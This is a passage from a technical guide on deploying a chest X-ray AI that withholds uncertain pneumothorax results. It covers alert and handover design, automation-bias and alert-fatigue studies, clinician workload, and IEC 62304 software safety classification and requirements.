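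It meets the first limit only narrowly, though. With just 8 misses, the true rate could be nearly 2 in 1,000, so the team needs more test films or a stricter threshold before it can claim to meet the limit. Some patients' risk can also be much higher than the average. Under the cost rule, a patient with a 2.9% chance of a collapsed lung, 29 times the average risk the plan allows, would still get "no pneumothorax". The plan may also need a limit for individual films.

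A team can use the cost rule to choose among thresholds that meet all the criteria, but a threshold that fails any of them is unacceptable even if its average cost is low. If no threshold meets them all, the team has to improve the model, arrange more readers or narrow the intended use rather than relax the criteria.

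## Alerting the clinician and handing over the case

When the gate withholds a film, someone in the hospital has to handle it. The designers decide whom the tool alerts, how soon, and with what information.

### What a handover has to specify

Cardoso and colleagues warn that passing withheld cases straight to clinicians can delay care, leave gaps in the workflow and add to the burden on staff. An alert that reads "please review" does little to prevent this. The table lists eight things to settle before a handover, with possible choices for the X-ray tool. The times are assumptions that emergency doctors and radiologists would need to check.

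| Item | Choice for the X-ray tool | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The duty radiologist, or the radiology trainee on call at night. The emergency doctor who ordered the film also gets a notice | Each assumes that the other is reading the film |
| Channel | A task on the reader's worklist and a message to their phone, plus a notice in the ordering doctor's result field | The alert sits on a screen that nobody is watching |
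| Urgency | Ahead of every film except those the tool has flagged as positive | The film waits behind routine work |
| Reason | One line, such as "blurred by movement" | The reader cannot tell whether to repeat the film or study it |
| What is shown | The film, earlier films and the patient's symptoms, but no score | The reader starts from the model's guess |
| Deadline | A recorded reading within 30 minutes | "Urgent" means something different to each reader |
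| Acknowledgement | A named reader accepts the film within 10 minutes | The ordering doctor does not know whether anyone is coming |
| No response | The task passes to the senior emergency doctor | The film waits for the ordinary report, hours later |

The software should alert both the radiologist, who has the skill to read the film, and the emergency doctor, who is treating the patient and might send them home. Both need to know when a reader accepts the film and when that reader records a finding. A reader can accept the film with one tap on a phone without reading it, so the software should keep the case open until there is a finding. The hospital could also make the alert reappear when a doctor starts to discharge the patient, because missing it then would be most dangerous.

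The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* similarly recommends explicit abstention when the input is unsuitable, a route to expert review, and a record of each time a clinician overrides the software.

### A good alert and a bad one

The emergency doctor might see this at two in the morning:

> Pneumothorax AI: analysis complete. No result (12%). Please correlate clinically.

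"Analysis complete" suggests that the tool worked. "No result" is one word away from "no pneumothorax", and the 12% encourages the doctor to treat it as a negative. The last sentence gives the task to nobody in particular. A better alert would be:

> NOT READ: the AI tool gave no reading of Amina Yusuf's chest X-ray (bed 6, taken at 02:05) because movement blurred the edge of the right lung. A collapsed lung is still possible. Dr Osei (radiology, on call) accepted the film at 02:12 and will report by 02:40. If you hear nothing by then, call 5512.

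The alert puts the most important words first, so they remain if another system cuts the text short. It also names the disease that nobody has ruled out and the person the doctor should call.

"No result" must never look like "no finding", because clinicians tend to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this tendency "AI Omission Trust". The tool should therefore never leave a result field empty. It needs a separate "not read" status, with its own wording, colour and symbol, wherever a result can appear, including the department's patient list, where a doctor may see only a small icon.

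The reason should be short. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator looked at bar charts of the factors behind a model's predictions of heart attack risk. The data scientists found the charts simple, but the clinicians said they would take too long to interpret in practice. For the X-ray tool, one line for each kind of check would be enough. A blurred film needs a repeat, a film from an unfamiliar machine needs an ordinary reading and a report to the manufacturer, and a borderline finding needs a careful look.

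Clinicians can misread even a short alert. In a study of alerts on chest X-rays, described below, one physician took a warning about an abnormal explanation to mean that the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion". A manufacturer should ask emergency doctors what they think an alert means before asking whether they like it.

### Should the clinician see the doubtful result?

The main dispute in handover design is whether the person taking over the case should see the model's doubtful result. Earlier calculations showed that the answer depends on how people respond to seeing it, which several experiments have measured.

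*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a non-medical experiment in which 198 people recruited online judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, half of which it had predicted correctly. Each person saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: with no information about the AI, with a notice that it had deferred, with its prediction, and with both the notice and the prediction.

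People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% with the notice alone, the highest of the four conditions. The researchers suspect the notice made people concentrate harder. Overall, people were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they did not.

The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the AI was right, most people were already right, and seeing its prediction without a notice raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing, and seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

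Those two effects cancel out if about 63% of the doubtful predictions are right. In the X-ray example, the tool is right on about 73% of the 1,000 films that the gate withholds. If doctors responded in the same way, showing them the result would raise their accuracy by a little over one point. That figure is not a sound basis for a design, because spotting distant zebras is unlike reading X-rays and accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their results will hold for other tasks or for experts. In this calculation, the effect of showing withheld results depends on how often they are right, which a manufacturer can measure.

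In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a closer medical test with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination, and chose a treatment for each condition they thought was present. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of any prediction the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

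The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was marked as harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. For the X-ray tool, undertreatment is the more worrying error because it corresponds to a missed collapsed lung. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the condition was absent. Every clinician in that group had ticked a box beforehand confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". One explanation at the start was apparently not enough,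 which is a reason to repeat the point in every alert.

Some of the rise in undertreatment may have a cause other than withholding. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or case order could have contributed, and the rise was almost the same in both groups. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that withholding did contribute. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, undertreatment was 13 percentage points higher with withholding than without AI, compared with 2 points among those who had. Those who had used them also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

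The experiment's setup also favored withholding, because about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, whereas a real gate hides many correct ones. The X-ray tool would hide 38 correct results for every 12 misses among patients with a collapsed lung.

A third approach is to show the result with a warning. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians 26 chest X-rays, each with an AI's opinion on whether it showed pneumonia. Some X-rays carried alerts, including one that flagged X-rays of children as unlike the training data. All four non-radiologists wanted that alert, but only one radiologist did. Another radiologist called it a nuisance for the AI to make excuses for itself. The researchers asked six of the eight physicians whether they wanted the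 AI's suggestion when it was less reliable. Two said no, and four wanted it in at least some situations.

The researchers then tested alerts for unusually high or low AI confidence on 33 radiologists. Each read nine films with the alerts and nine without, giving an opinion before and after seeing the AI's result. The alerts made no significant difference to how far the radiologists moved towards the right answer. The films may have been too easy, since the radiologists' first answers were right on seven of every eight films where the AI's confidence was unusual. The second study did not include the alert for unfamiliar images, so it does not show whether that alert improves accuracy.

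Explaining a model's uncertainty to clinicians might work better than only reporting it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model's help. Uncertainty scores alone did not stop them from being overconfident in its predictions. When the researchers added an explanation of the uncertainty, the experts became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the model had marked as uncertain. The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. The study had only five participants and nine questions, so the idea still needs testing on a larger group.

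A confidence percentage has the same weakness. The heart attack model that Alattal and colleagues studied reported 97% confidence for both a correct result and a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave student and qualified radiographers heat maps and an AI diagnosis with a confidence percentage for bone X-rays. This feedback generally improved accuracy when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. It also didn't help students on X-rays that showed disease.

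Notices had different effects in these experiments. In the Serengeti study they made people more accurate, in the respiratory study they may have led clinicians to treat too little, and the radiologists' alerts made no measurable difference. Differences in the displays may explain some of this. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians still saw predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one the AI had left out. The X-ray tool avoids that problem because it looks for only one condition.

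For the X-ray tool, the evidence favours keeping the doubtful result off the emergency doctor's screen. The reader could see it after recording their own reading, which preserves some of the value of the 38 correct results without letting the model's guess influence that reading. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so a hospital could count how often the result corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. None of these experiments compared showing the result after the first reading with hiding it altogether, so the manufacturer would have to test this.

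Showing the result late will not correct every missed case, because clinicians may not accept it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the esophagus, doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

### Following wrong advice and checking less

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. The table shows how accurate people were in three experiments when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

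| Task and participants | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast imaging, radiology residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Autism diagnosis, clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The mammogram figures come from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists first read ten mammograms with suggestions that were always right, which built their trust. They then read 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. The researchers had made up the suggestions and told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product.

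Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) is far higher than in real systems. But it is close to the roughly 27% error rate among the X-ray tool's doubtful results. A design that shows those results would give doctors many films of the kind these radiologists read worst.

The second experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 residents on 15 invented cases. Advanced residents scored 90.7% with estimates that fitted the case and 89.3% with estimates that did not. Early-stage residents fell from about 77% to 45%, as inferred from the overall figures. Residents reported much less confidence in the estimates that did not fit, with a median score of 2 instead of 4, but this distrust did not fully protect them. The difference between the groups matters at night, when the person reading a film without its AI result is likely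 to be a junior doctor.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to feel more confident when the software was on, but their confidence did not correspond to whether the software was right. A hospital therefore cannot rely on clinicians to notice when they are following bad advice.

Training may not prevent this either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no added errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

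Complacency means checking less carefully because a system is also checking. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

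This effect matters most for the results that the X-ray tool releases. The earlier estimate of six hazardous situations a year assumed that emergency doctors would spot half of the tool's 12 confident misses. If they could spot half on their own, and the tool reduced that share as much as in the breast-screening study, they would spot only about 27%, leaving about nine hazardous situations a year. A gate cannot correct this, because it released those results.

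Clinicians can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described excessive trust or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing errors, sometimes even when the system was performing as expected.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them. Doctors commonly override more than half of the drug-safety alerts in electronic prescribing systems, often for good reasons, such as when the patient has taken a flagged combination of drugs safely for years. But overriding can become a habit, and doctors may then dismiss important alerts too.

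Poor alerts can go unnoticed because a doctor who sees them one patient at a time cannot easily work out how many are false or how many cases are missed. According to Sánchez, an independent test of an American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, covered 38,455 hospital stays. It found that about 88% of the model's alerts were false and that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed it.

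The X-ray tool's handovers would look even worse on the same measure. Of the 1,000 films it withholds a year, 50 show a collapsed lung, so 95% of the alerts lead to a film that doesn't. If 20 readers share the films equally, each gets about 50 a year. A reader then has a 36% chance of finding no collapsed lung in 20 consecutive alerts, over about five months, and might naturally conclude that the alerts are not worth hurrying for.

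It can help to word the alert as "nobody has read this film", which is true every time, because a warning of a possible emergency will seem wrong 19 times out of 20. The hospital can then judge readers' responses by whether they read the film before the deadline, not by how often they found disease.

*Validation of safety requirements*, practical guidance for healthcare AI from the University of York, includes an example in which the design must clearly define when an alert is raised and avoid overloading staff. For the X-ray tool, that could mean sending one alert per film, not repeating it to someone who has already accepted it, and making no sound for films the tool has read normally.

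Alerts can speed up care when the team is ready to act. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked brain arteries and sent a group message to the treatment team. Among 243 treated patients, the time to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The trial tested detection and messaging together, so it does not show how much the messages contributed. Stroke centres also have a team whose job is to respond, but a group message about a withheld X-ray could leave everyone assuming that somebody else will read the image. Each withheld X-ray therefore needs one named reader.

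### The workload of 1,000 withheld films

If a gate withholds 1,000 films a year, clinicians have an average of 2.7 a day to read. At ten minutes each, including finding the film and recording the result, this takes 167 hours a year. That workload looks manageable, and the threshold rule's penalty for a handover should account for it.

The films will not arrive evenly. Even if they came at random, about 22 days a year would bring six or more. They may also cluster at night, when fewer experienced staff are there to position patients who are too sick to stand for an X-ray. If 600 of the 1,000 arrive on night shifts, the average is only 1.6 a night, but about 31 nights a year will bring four or more. The trainee who reads them may also be covering the wards and the CT scanner. Staffing based on the daily average will therefore fall short on the nights when patients most need a reader.

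A new X-ray machine could cause a much larger increase. Suppose the share of withheld films jumps from 10% to 40%, and the extra films are no more likely to show a collapsed lung than the other films the gate used to release.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Films withheld a day | 2.7 | 11 |
| Reading time a day | 27 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Withheld films that show a collapsed lung | 5% | 2.5% |
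| Collapsed lungs withheld, at a yearly rate | 50 | 100 |

Twice as many patients with a collapsed lung now depend on the reader, and each alert is half as likely to involve a collapsed lung. Suppose readers still miss 15% of the collapsed lungs on the films they read, but the share of alerts that go unanswered rises to 25%. The department then misses about 36% of the collapsed lungs among the withheld results, which is above the 24% at which the gate stops reducing misses.

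The handover plan therefore needs a daily limit on withheld films. A limit of eight would be exceeded by chance less than once a year at the normal rate, but on about three days in four after the change. Exceeding it could trigger a single message telling the department to treat every film as unread and the manufacturer to investigate. That would be safer than continuing to send the trainee a separate alert for each film.

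Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose adding models to reduce the load on human reviewers. In their design for language-model systems, a cheap model sorts the cases, a stronger one screens them, and the strongest checks the doubtful ones before any reach a person. They argue that sending a mid-range model's many false positives straight to reviewers would overload them. All three authors list a company, healthPrecision, as an affiliation, and the paper presents a framework, not a trial. A second model could safely shorten the X-ray tool's queue only if it did not share the first model's mistakes.

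### Sending the film to the right reader

Cardoso and colleagues propose that the hospital's AI platform assign each withheld case automatically. It would use configurable rules to choose a radiologist by subspecialty and availability, then notify that radiologist. It would also track how many withheld cases each person receives, link each case to the patient's record, and log every handover with its reason. The paper includes no test of this design.

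The two main criteria, availability and expertise, can conflict. At three in the morning, the best chest radiologist may be asleep and the only available reader may be a trainee. A collapsed lung can become dangerous within hours, so for this tool availability should come first, with a specialist checking the trainee's reading in the morning. A screening programme for slow-growing disease could reasonably wait for the specialist.

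The reason for withholding should also affect where the film goes. If the top of the lung is outside the frame, the request for a repeat should go straight to the radiographer, because sending the film to a radiologist first only adds delay. If the file contains a knee X-ray, somebody has to find the missing chest film. Only films that are good enough to read need to go to a reader.

Tracking each person's workload also helps, because the same number of withheld films can be much harder for one trainee to handle than for three readers sharing them. The rules should stop assigning films to anyone who already has several waiting. They also need a final recipient who cannot be "unavailable", such as the senior doctor in charge of the emergency department.

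### Usability and alarm standards

The usability standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for designing the alert and handover. The manufacturer describes the users and where they work, identifies the errors they could make, and writes out the scenarios in which an error could lead to harm. For the X-ray tool, one scenario might be that a doctor with eight patients opens the results list on a phone, sees a grey icon beside a name and discharges the patient. The manufacturer then improves the design through repeated trials with users and finishes with a formal evaluation of the scenarios that matter most for safety.

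York's guidance suggests checking such requirements with clinicians through interviews and simulations. Simulations are more useful for alerts, because a doctor who reads a message correctly in an interview may still overlook it during a busy shift.

IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarm systems in medical electrical equipment, such as bedside monitors. A diagnostic tool that runs as software on ordinary hospital computers would normally fall outside its scope. The standard could apply if the manufacturer built the tool into a mobile X-ray machine that sounded an alarm.

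Its way of ranking alarms is still useful. It sets priority by how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon that harm could occur. By these criteria, an unread film from a patient with chest pain deserves a fairly high priority. But if every alert sounded like an emergency, staff would soon stop hurrying to respond. A reasonable compromise is to start with a quiet task and a phone message, and to use a louder alarm only if nobody accepts the film in time. The loud alarm then means that the handover has failed, which is rarer and always needs a response.

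### Is the clinician a sound fallback?

The person who takes over a withheld case may not do better than the model, because withheld cases are harder than average for people too. In the Serengeti study, volunteers labelling the ordinary photographs were right about 96% of the time, while participants who saw the deferred ones without any information about the AI were right 58.4% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the groups were different and the researchers had chosen the deferred photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Still, participants were right less often on the photographs the AI had misclassified (50.5%) than on those it had classified correctly (66.3%).

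The alert may also change how clinicians perform. Suppose emergency doctors miss 15% of collapsed lungs on ordinary films and 20% on the films the gate withholds. If the alert increased their misses in the same proportion as undertreatment rose in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, they would miss about 27% on the withheld films, more than the 24% the model would have missed on the same patients.

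Clinicians' skills may also decline. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

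A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, and the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding such a polyp. The less experienced group found more polyps while using the AI, but did not clearly keep that improvement afterwards.

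Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This offers little reassurance about the X-ray tool, because its users resemble the Polish doctors. They would have the tool's result for nine films in ten and would have to read the tenth without it.

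They would also get little practice at finding the disease without the tool. Suppose 20 emergency doctors share the department's work equally and have to read the withheld films themselves. Before the department had the tool, each doctor read about ten films a year that showed a collapsed lung. With the gate, each reads only two or three such films a year without the tool's result, and those are among the hardest.

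The example requirements in York's guidance include training and continued exposure to maintain clinicians' core skills. A hospital could provide that exposure by having doctors record their own reading of some ordinary films before the tool displays its result. If each doctor did this for 100 films a year, about two would show a collapsed lung, which is too few to maintain a skill or measure its loss. The hospital would therefore also need a set of practice films with many more collapsed lungs, including blurred films and films with skin folds, like those for which the gate withholds results.

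## Building the safeguard under IEC 62304

A handover protects the patient only if the software starts it every time it should, even when part of the software has failed. Under IEC 62304, the software's safety class (A, B or C) determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to build and maintain it. Class C is for software that could contribute to the worst injuries.

### How the standard assigns a safety class

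The edition in force combines the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment. Kaestner, a technical expert in the working group behind the standard, describes the classification as three steps in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*.

1. The team asks whether a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. If it couldn't, the software is class A.
2. The team takes account of risk control measures outside the software. If these make the risk acceptable, the software is also class A.
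3. If the risk is still unacceptable, the team looks at the possible injury. Software that could contribute to death or serious injury is class C, and the rest is class B.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such damage or impairment.

According to the Johner Institute, a manufacturer of class A software must document the requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and the testing of the software's parts, separately and together. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit, the smallest part into which the manufacturer divides the software. Software counts as class C until the manufacturer classifies it.

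Only measures outside the software count in the second step, because a control inside the software can fail along with the rest of it. A manufacturer also cannot lower the class by arguing that patients are better off with the tool than without it.

Throughout these steps, the team assumes that the software will fail. This assumption applies only to choosing the class, and the Johner Institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the sentence in the standard that sets this limit. If a team could choose its own probability of failure, it might argue that careful development makes failure unlikely. That argument would be circular, because the class determines how careful the development has to be.

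Even if a software failure is certain, harm is not, since a doctor may notice the error in time. Sources differ on whether this can lower the software's safety class when the possible injury is serious. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* describes any risk of serious injury as unacceptable, so severity alone would decide the class. Kaestner points out that the overall probability of harm can still be low, which can affect the class. Kaestner's reading fits the current text better, because the 2015 amendment introduced a risk-based approach to classification.

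The Johner Institute also objects that classes B and C apply to software with an unacceptable risk, although manufacturers generally may not sell such products. The contradiction is smaller than it seems because manufacturers classify the software by assuming that it fails and ignoring every control inside it, whereas the finished device has those controls and should rarely fail.

### Classifying the parts of the X-ray tool

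Suppose a bug makes the X-ray tool report "no pneumothorax" on every film. Over a year, 200 of those films would show a collapsed lung. If doctors spotted half of them and one in ten of the remaining patients came to serious harm, as assumed earlier, the bug would seriously harm ten patients a year. That risk would be unacceptable under any plausible risk management plan, and a collapsed lung can kill, so the tool is class C.

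Each part of the tool then has the same class unless the manufacturer documents why a lower one is justified.

| Part | Failure to assume | Hazardous situation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It gives a low score to a film that shows a collapsed lung | The doctor plans care on a wrong result | C |
| Gate | It releases a result that it should have withheld | The doctor plans care on a wrong result | C |
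| Alert service | It never sends the alert | The patient waits for hours, and nobody knows that the film needs a reader | C |
| Display | It leaves the field blank or shows another patient's result | The doctor takes the film to be normal | C |

Software that implements a risk control measure takes its class from the risk it controls, so the gate does not qualify for a lower class just because it makes no diagnosis. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) applies this rule to a protective system that monitors a control system. The protective system is class C if the control system could cause death or serious injury, even if the protective system itself would probably never do so. The same reasoning applies to the alert service, which is meant to limit the harm from a missing result.

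Some parts can have a lower class. A module that counts films for the hospital's monthly invoice could be class A if the manufacturer shows that it cannot disturb the rest of the tool. The system would still be class C, because a system takes the highest class among its parts.

### Does a clinician's review lower the class?

The emergency doctor looks at the film as well as the tool's result, and a radiologist reads the film later. If these checks count as external controls and make the risk acceptable, the tool drops from class C to class A. The manufacturer could then leave out much of the documentation and testing.

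The amended standard's wording supports counting them, because it refers to measures external to the software without limiting those measures to hardware. The Johner Institute gives four examples of external measures, one of which is a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. It adds that the manufacturer must confirm that such a measure works, which usually requires usability tests when the measure depends on a person.

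Team-NB's document takes the opposite view, that neither training nor a doctor's review can lower the class. Only hardware controls can, and only by one level. Its answers carried some authority because experts from industry and test institutes wrote them, and the reviewers included some notified bodies (the organisations that certify devices in the EU) and the group that developed the standard. But the document interprets the 2006 text, and the 2015 amendment replaced the wording about hardware, so a manufacturer can no longer treat the 2013 answer as settling the question.

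Even without the old wording, relying on a clinician has a practical problem, because a doctor who has just read "no pneumothorax" is not an independent check on that result. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the advice was wrong. If the alert service fails, the person who should review the film may not know the film exists. The radiologist's formal report is more independent, but it arrives after the doctor has acted.

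The example also shows how reliable the doctor would have to be. Suppose the risk management plan accepts at most one serious harm in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. If the tool reports every film as negative and doctors overlook a share x of the 200 collapsed lungs, then

200 × x × 0.1 ≤ 0.05

so x can be at most 0.0025. Doctors could overlook only one collapsed lung in 400, and a usability test with a few dozen participants could not demonstrate that. The figure depends on an invented limit, but even a limit ten times looser would require doctors to catch 97.5% of the cases on their own.

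A manufacturer of a second reader would have a better argument. If the radiologist has to record a reading before seeing the tool's result, a wrong or missing result leaves that reading in place. The manufacturer would need evidence that radiologists rarely change a correct reading to match a wrong result.

Notified bodies have also disagreed with manufacturers about indirect harm. One question in Team-NB's document includes a complaint that auditors used the word "indirectly" in the definition of serious injury to put most diagnostic software in class C. IEC deleted "directly or indirectly" from that definition in 2015, but the change is little help to diagnostic manufacturers because the standard's introduction still requires them to consider misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment.

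The Johner Institute considers most arguments over whether software belongs in class B or class C a waste of time, since professional developers write detailed designs and test units anyway. It recommends working to class C throughout. For the X-ray tool, it makes sense to accept class C and include the doctor's review in the ISO 14971 analysis, where the team can use a measured figure for how often that review works.

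### Three requirements for withholding

The software requirements must include the risk control measures that the software implements, so withholding a result must be written as a set of requirements. Team-NB advises writing each requirement so that a tester can conclude "accepted" or "not accepted". "The tool shall handle uncertain results safely" does not allow this because two testers could reasonably disagree about what it means.

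The next table gives three requirements that a tester can check. The 10-minute limit and the phone number come from the handover plan, and the other times are assumptions.

| Event | Required behaviour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | If the gate has sent no decision within 120 seconds of the film's arrival, the display shows "NOT READ: timed out" and the alert service opens a task for the duty reader. A result that arrives later stays off the emergency doctor's screen. | Delay the model by 119 seconds, by 121 seconds and indefinitely |
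| Gate failure | The display shows a result only if it has a release decision from the gate for the same film and an approved version of the model. Without one, it shows "NOT READ" and the alert service opens a task. | Stop the gate, corrupt its decision, and send it a decision for a different film |
| Alert failure | If the message service does not confirm delivery within 60 seconds, the display tells the emergency doctor to call 5512. If no reader accepts the film within 10 minutes, the task goes to the senior emergency doctor through a separate channel. | Disconnect the message service, then the worklist, then both |

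The second requirement makes withholding the default. The display shows a result only if the gate has released it, so a gate crash withholds every result. If the display instead showed every result unless the gate blocked it, a crash would release them all.

The rule about late results matters because the handover may already be under way when a late result arrives. Without the rule, "no pneumothorax" could replace "NOT READ" on the emergency doctor's screen while the radiologist is opening the film. The doctor might then discharge the patient without waiting for the reading.

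None of these requirements helps if the whole tool loses power, because its display cannot show a notice. The hospital can guard against this by having its patient record system write "NOT READ" when it registers the film. The tool replaces those words only when it releases a result, so if the power fails before then, the screen still correctly shows "NOT READ". This measure is outside the manufacturer's software, so the manufacturer has to describe it in the installation instructions and check that it works at each hospital.

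If the gate failed, the tool would withhold all 27 films a day, exceeding the daily limit of eight and triggering the handover plan's single message to the department. A detected crash should trigger that message at once, without waiting for the ninth withheld film.

### Keeping the gate separate from the model

The architecture describes how the software's parts connect. In the X-ray tool, the model sends its score to the gate and has no other route to the display. The gate sends its decision to the display and, when it withholds a result, also to the alert service.

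The manufacturer also has to decide how firmly to separate the parts. IEC 62304 calls this segregation, and Team-NB explains it as a way to stop software items from influencing each other unintentionally. It works on three levels:

- Functional segregation puts a layer of code around a component so that the rest of the system can use only the functions it needs.
- Logical segregation gives components separate areas of memory.
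- Physical segregation runs them on separate processors.

Running the model and the gate as separate operating-system processes would often be enough. The model could then crash or run out of memory without stopping the gate, and a bug in the model's code could not overwrite the gate's thresholds. The manufacturer still has to show that this separation works. Team-NB recommends analysing possible faults first, then testing the software while it is short of computing resources. For the X-ray tool, a tester could send 50 films at once, fill the server's memory and check that the gate still meets its 120-second limit.

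The gate's decision depends on the model's score, however well the manufacturer segregates the two programs. If a skin fold causes the model to output a score of 0.01, the gate receives that score and releases "no pneumothorax".

A separate gate does not lower the model's class if both belong to the same software system. The Johner Institute, however, accepts a second, independent software system on its own hardware as an external measure, so a gate on a hospital's shared AI platform might lower the class of the model's software. Under Team-NB's older answer it would not, because the second system is not purely hardware. Even under the Johner Institute's reading, the gate would have to catch enough of the model's failures to make the risk acceptable, and that is hard to show when the model can be confidently wrong.

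The main advantage of a separate gate is its simplicity. Its central rule can be a few lines of code that compare a score with two thresholds. A developer can read every line and test every branch, which is not possible with a network that has millions of learned parameters. The manufacturer can also correct a fault in the gate without retraining the model.

Engineers in other industries have found that this simplicity has drawbacks. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries, about safety-critical machine learning. Interviewees said existing safety standards fit trained models poorly, so companies often rely on a conventional monitor to make the system safe. One developer of perception systems objected that "the safety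 is now moved from the model to the monitor" and argued that safety should come from both together.

The X-ray tool shows why that objection is sound. With its gate at 90% coverage, the tool still releases eight misses a year. A manufacturer that neglected the training data to work only on the gate would leave those eight misses in place and might add more.

The interviewees raised several other problems that a medical manufacturer could face:

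- A monitor needs computing power and time. If the gate uses Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs of three seconds each, the check takes 150 seconds and every film exceeds the 120-second limit.
- A monitor also rejects correct results. One interviewee reported that the rate of true positives fell when results had to pass a second opinion. The X-ray tool's gate similarly withholds 38 correct findings of a collapsed lung a year.
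- Developers may be unable to see inside the model. One said that a supplier would not reveal all the details, which would rule out a check based on the network's inner layers.
- Developers were unsure which confidence measure to use and how it related to correct behaviour.

None of the five companies in the study was a medical manufacturer, and ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The problems are still useful as a list of questions to settle before finalizing the architecture, because adding a separate gate later could mean rebuilding the route from the model to the screen.

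### Third-party components

The tool will also contain software that its manufacturer did not write, such as an operating system, a library for running neural networks and perhaps the network itself. IEC 62304 calls a component SOUP (software of unknown provenance) if it was not developed for use in a medical device or if adequate records of its development are missing.

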